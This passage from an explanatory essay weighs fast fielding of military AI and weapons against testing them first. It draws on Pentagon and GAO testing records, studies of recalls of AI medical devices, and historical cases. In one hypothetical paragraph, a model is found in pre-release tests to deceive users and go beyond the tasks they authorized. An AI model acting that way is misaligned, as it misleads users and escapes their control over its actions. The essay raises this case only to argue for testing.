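Supporters of speed can fairly cite that outcome, because the faults were fixable and the rifle turned out well. But soldiers discovered those faults in firefights and suffered for it. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Hay adds the example of the first British tanks, most of which broke down or got stuck on the Somme in 1916. The army needed years of experiments to learn how to use them. That case supports both sides, since early use started the learning, but the tanks were of little help in the battle for which they had been rushed into service.

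### The case for testing first

The last two directors of the Pentagon's operational test office before the 2025 cuts made the opposing argument. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) warn that a good demonstration or a contractor's glowing report can create false confidence by hiding a flaw that only an independent test would reveal. In their example, one model of drone cannot connect through one network under one condition. Nobody has tested that combination, so the flaw is not discovered until a whole chain of sensors and weapons stops working in battle.

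They are defending the office they used to run, and their article names no weapon whose flaws the office caught. But they know test results that the public has never seen, and they do not defend the old pace. They want testers to use more simulation and automation, and they would let front-line units try small updates in controlled, reversible trials. Hegseth said in his speech that testing "early and often is essential at certain stages". The two sides differ mainly over whether a unit may depend on a system before the tests are done, and over who decides when they are done.

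The argument for testing first is that untested systems fail more often, failures cost more once a system is in use, and operators adopt tested systems faster because they trust them.

### Whether untested systems fail more often

Testing improves a system only if someone acts on the results, so the premise is about systems that their makers have tested and then repaired. No public military data compare the failure rates of AI systems that went through realistic trials with the rates of those that did not. The closest substitute comes from medicine, where American regulators publish the evidence behind each device and any later recalls.

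*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices cleared for sale in the United States. Nearly all had come through a route that does not require new trials on patients. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices on the same route. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

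Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Because recalls are rare, these devices were also nearly three times as likely to be recalled. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner, but large companies may also sell more devices, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

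A second analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covered 903 devices and found a less certain link between clinical studies and recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank once the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether a device included hardware. For a typical device, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped heavily.

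Ren and colleagues may have adjusted for too much, because they also controlled for the problems that users reported after release. If a lack of clinical study leads to more such problems, controlling for them hides part of the effect they were looking for. The two studies also draw on largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Neither study can show that a trial would have prevented a recall, because careful companies may both run trials and build better devices. Still, the lack of a trial is a useful warning sign for buyers. Ren and colleagues also found that the most commonly reported problems with recalled devices concerned how people used them. Testers who run a model on stored records would not find such problems, because no clinician is using the device.

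### What a fault costs before and after release

Suppose an AI company plans to release a model in October, but its tests in September show that the model deceives users and goes beyond the tasks they have authorized. If the company repairs the model and releases it in November instead, its customers wait a month.

That is a small sacrifice to keep a deceptive model away from them, but a company that fears losing customers to a rival may be unwilling to make it. The company is also judging its own product by its own standards. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite some of its testers' doubts and had to withdraw it within days.

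Holding the faulty model back would also protect the Pentagon. Under Hegseth's deadline, military users are due to receive a model within 30 days of its public release, so the deadline would not apply to a model the company never released.

The premise that failures do more harm in use than in testing is strongest for faults that an inexpensive test can find, like the torpedo's depth error. It does not apply to a fault that appears only against a real enemy, because no earlier test would have caught it. It is also weak for cheap drones whose failures harm only their owners.

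### Whether testing earns trust

Schmidt and Guertin argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. They call this "the speed of trust". Kane and Chaudhry make the same point about the 30-day deadline, arguing that if nobody has mapped how a model fails, operators will learn to distrust it and work around it, and rushing will have achieved nothing. Maven's analysts in Somalia did stop using software that marked too much.

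GenAI.mil's popularity is weak evidence that a commander would trust an untested agent to move troops. Its two million weekly users started without waiting for an operational test report, but Hegseth had ordered them to use it, and they can judge most of its output themselves.

People may also trust an untested system too much, as Schmidt and Guertin acknowledge. If they do, testing would sometimes slow adoption by giving operators good reasons to hold back. That would be a benefit, though a department that measures success by usage would see it as a failure. A more accurate premise would be that testing helps people adopt the right systems for the right tasks.

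### When testing is the obstacle

Opponents of testing first fairly complain that Pentagon testing can be slow and unrealistic, and that the people in charge of it may be protecting themselves. Officials are easily blamed for approving a weapon that later fails but seldom for making soldiers go without it for a year, so they have a reason to ask for one more trial.

GAO supported part of this complaint in December 2025. It compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated short cycles and regularly ask users for feedback. The policies for urgent needs and software included some of this approach, but those for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, included little of it. GAO called the testers' role "reactive" because they tend to find problems after programs have made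 their main decisions, when repairs take longest. Programs then report that problems found in testing delayed them.

Such a delay comes from the fault, which has to be repaired, and from testing late, which makes the repair slower. If the test were skipped, troops would discover the fault in battle. GAO therefore made 13 recommendations for involving testers earlier. The Pentagon and the services agreed fully with seven and partly with five, and the Navy rejected the one on formal feedback agreements with users. As of March 2026, all 13 were still open, with some target dates as late as January 2028.

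Self-protection can also lead organizations to resist testing. The Bureau of Ordnance defended the Mark 14 torpedo because the weapon was its responsibility, and a program office today has similar reasons to declare its product ready. An independent tester has less reason to hide faults, but also less reason to hurry. One remedy is to keep the tester independent but set an end date in advance, when the tester reports whatever it has found.

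### What data would decide the dispute

All seven premises are at least partly factual, and better records could test each of them.

| Premise | Data that would help decide it |
|---|---|
| Delay costs lives or position | Monthly losses without the system, and the share it prevents in a trial |
| Rivals will not wait | When rivals put comparable systems into real use, and how often these fail |
| People can fix faults in use | For each fault, the dates when it first did harm, when users reported it and when engineers fixed it |
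| Skipping tests saves time | Dated schedules for every step, including repairs after fielding |
| Untested systems fail more often | Failures per hour of use for similar systems with and without realistic trials |
| Failures cost more in use | The cost of similar faults found on a test range and in service |
| Testing speeds adoption | Use, and errors caught, in units with and without a test report |

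The Pentagon could most easily answer the question about time, because it already has the schedules and Hegseth has ordered monthly reports on how fast the pace-setting projects deploy. Evidence about rivals is the hardest to get and is probably secret.

An experiment could settle much of the question about trust. If 40 units were waiting for the same planning tool, the Pentagon could give it to all of them on schedule and also give 20 of them, chosen at random, a short report on where the tool fails. After three months, it could compare how much each group used the tool and how many planted errors each group caught.

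Even if all seven premises are true, the right decision depends on how large the effects are. Suppose a drone detector would save one life a month at a base, and testing it takes two months. If the base tests first, two people would die during the wait. If there is a 30% chance of a fault that would kill four people before anyone fixed it, and the test would find that fault half the time, testing would save 0.6 lives on average, so the base should field the detector now. If the same fault could bring down an airliner with 150 people on board, testing would save 22.5 lives on average, so the base should test first.

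That calculation counts every life equally, which is a moral choice. Waiting puts the soldiers at the base at risk, while much of the harm from a mistake would fall on the passengers, who have no say in the decision. Hegseth asked his department to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war". Data can show how many people each choice puts at risk, but deciding how much danger an army may impose on outsiders to protect its own troops requires a moral judgment.
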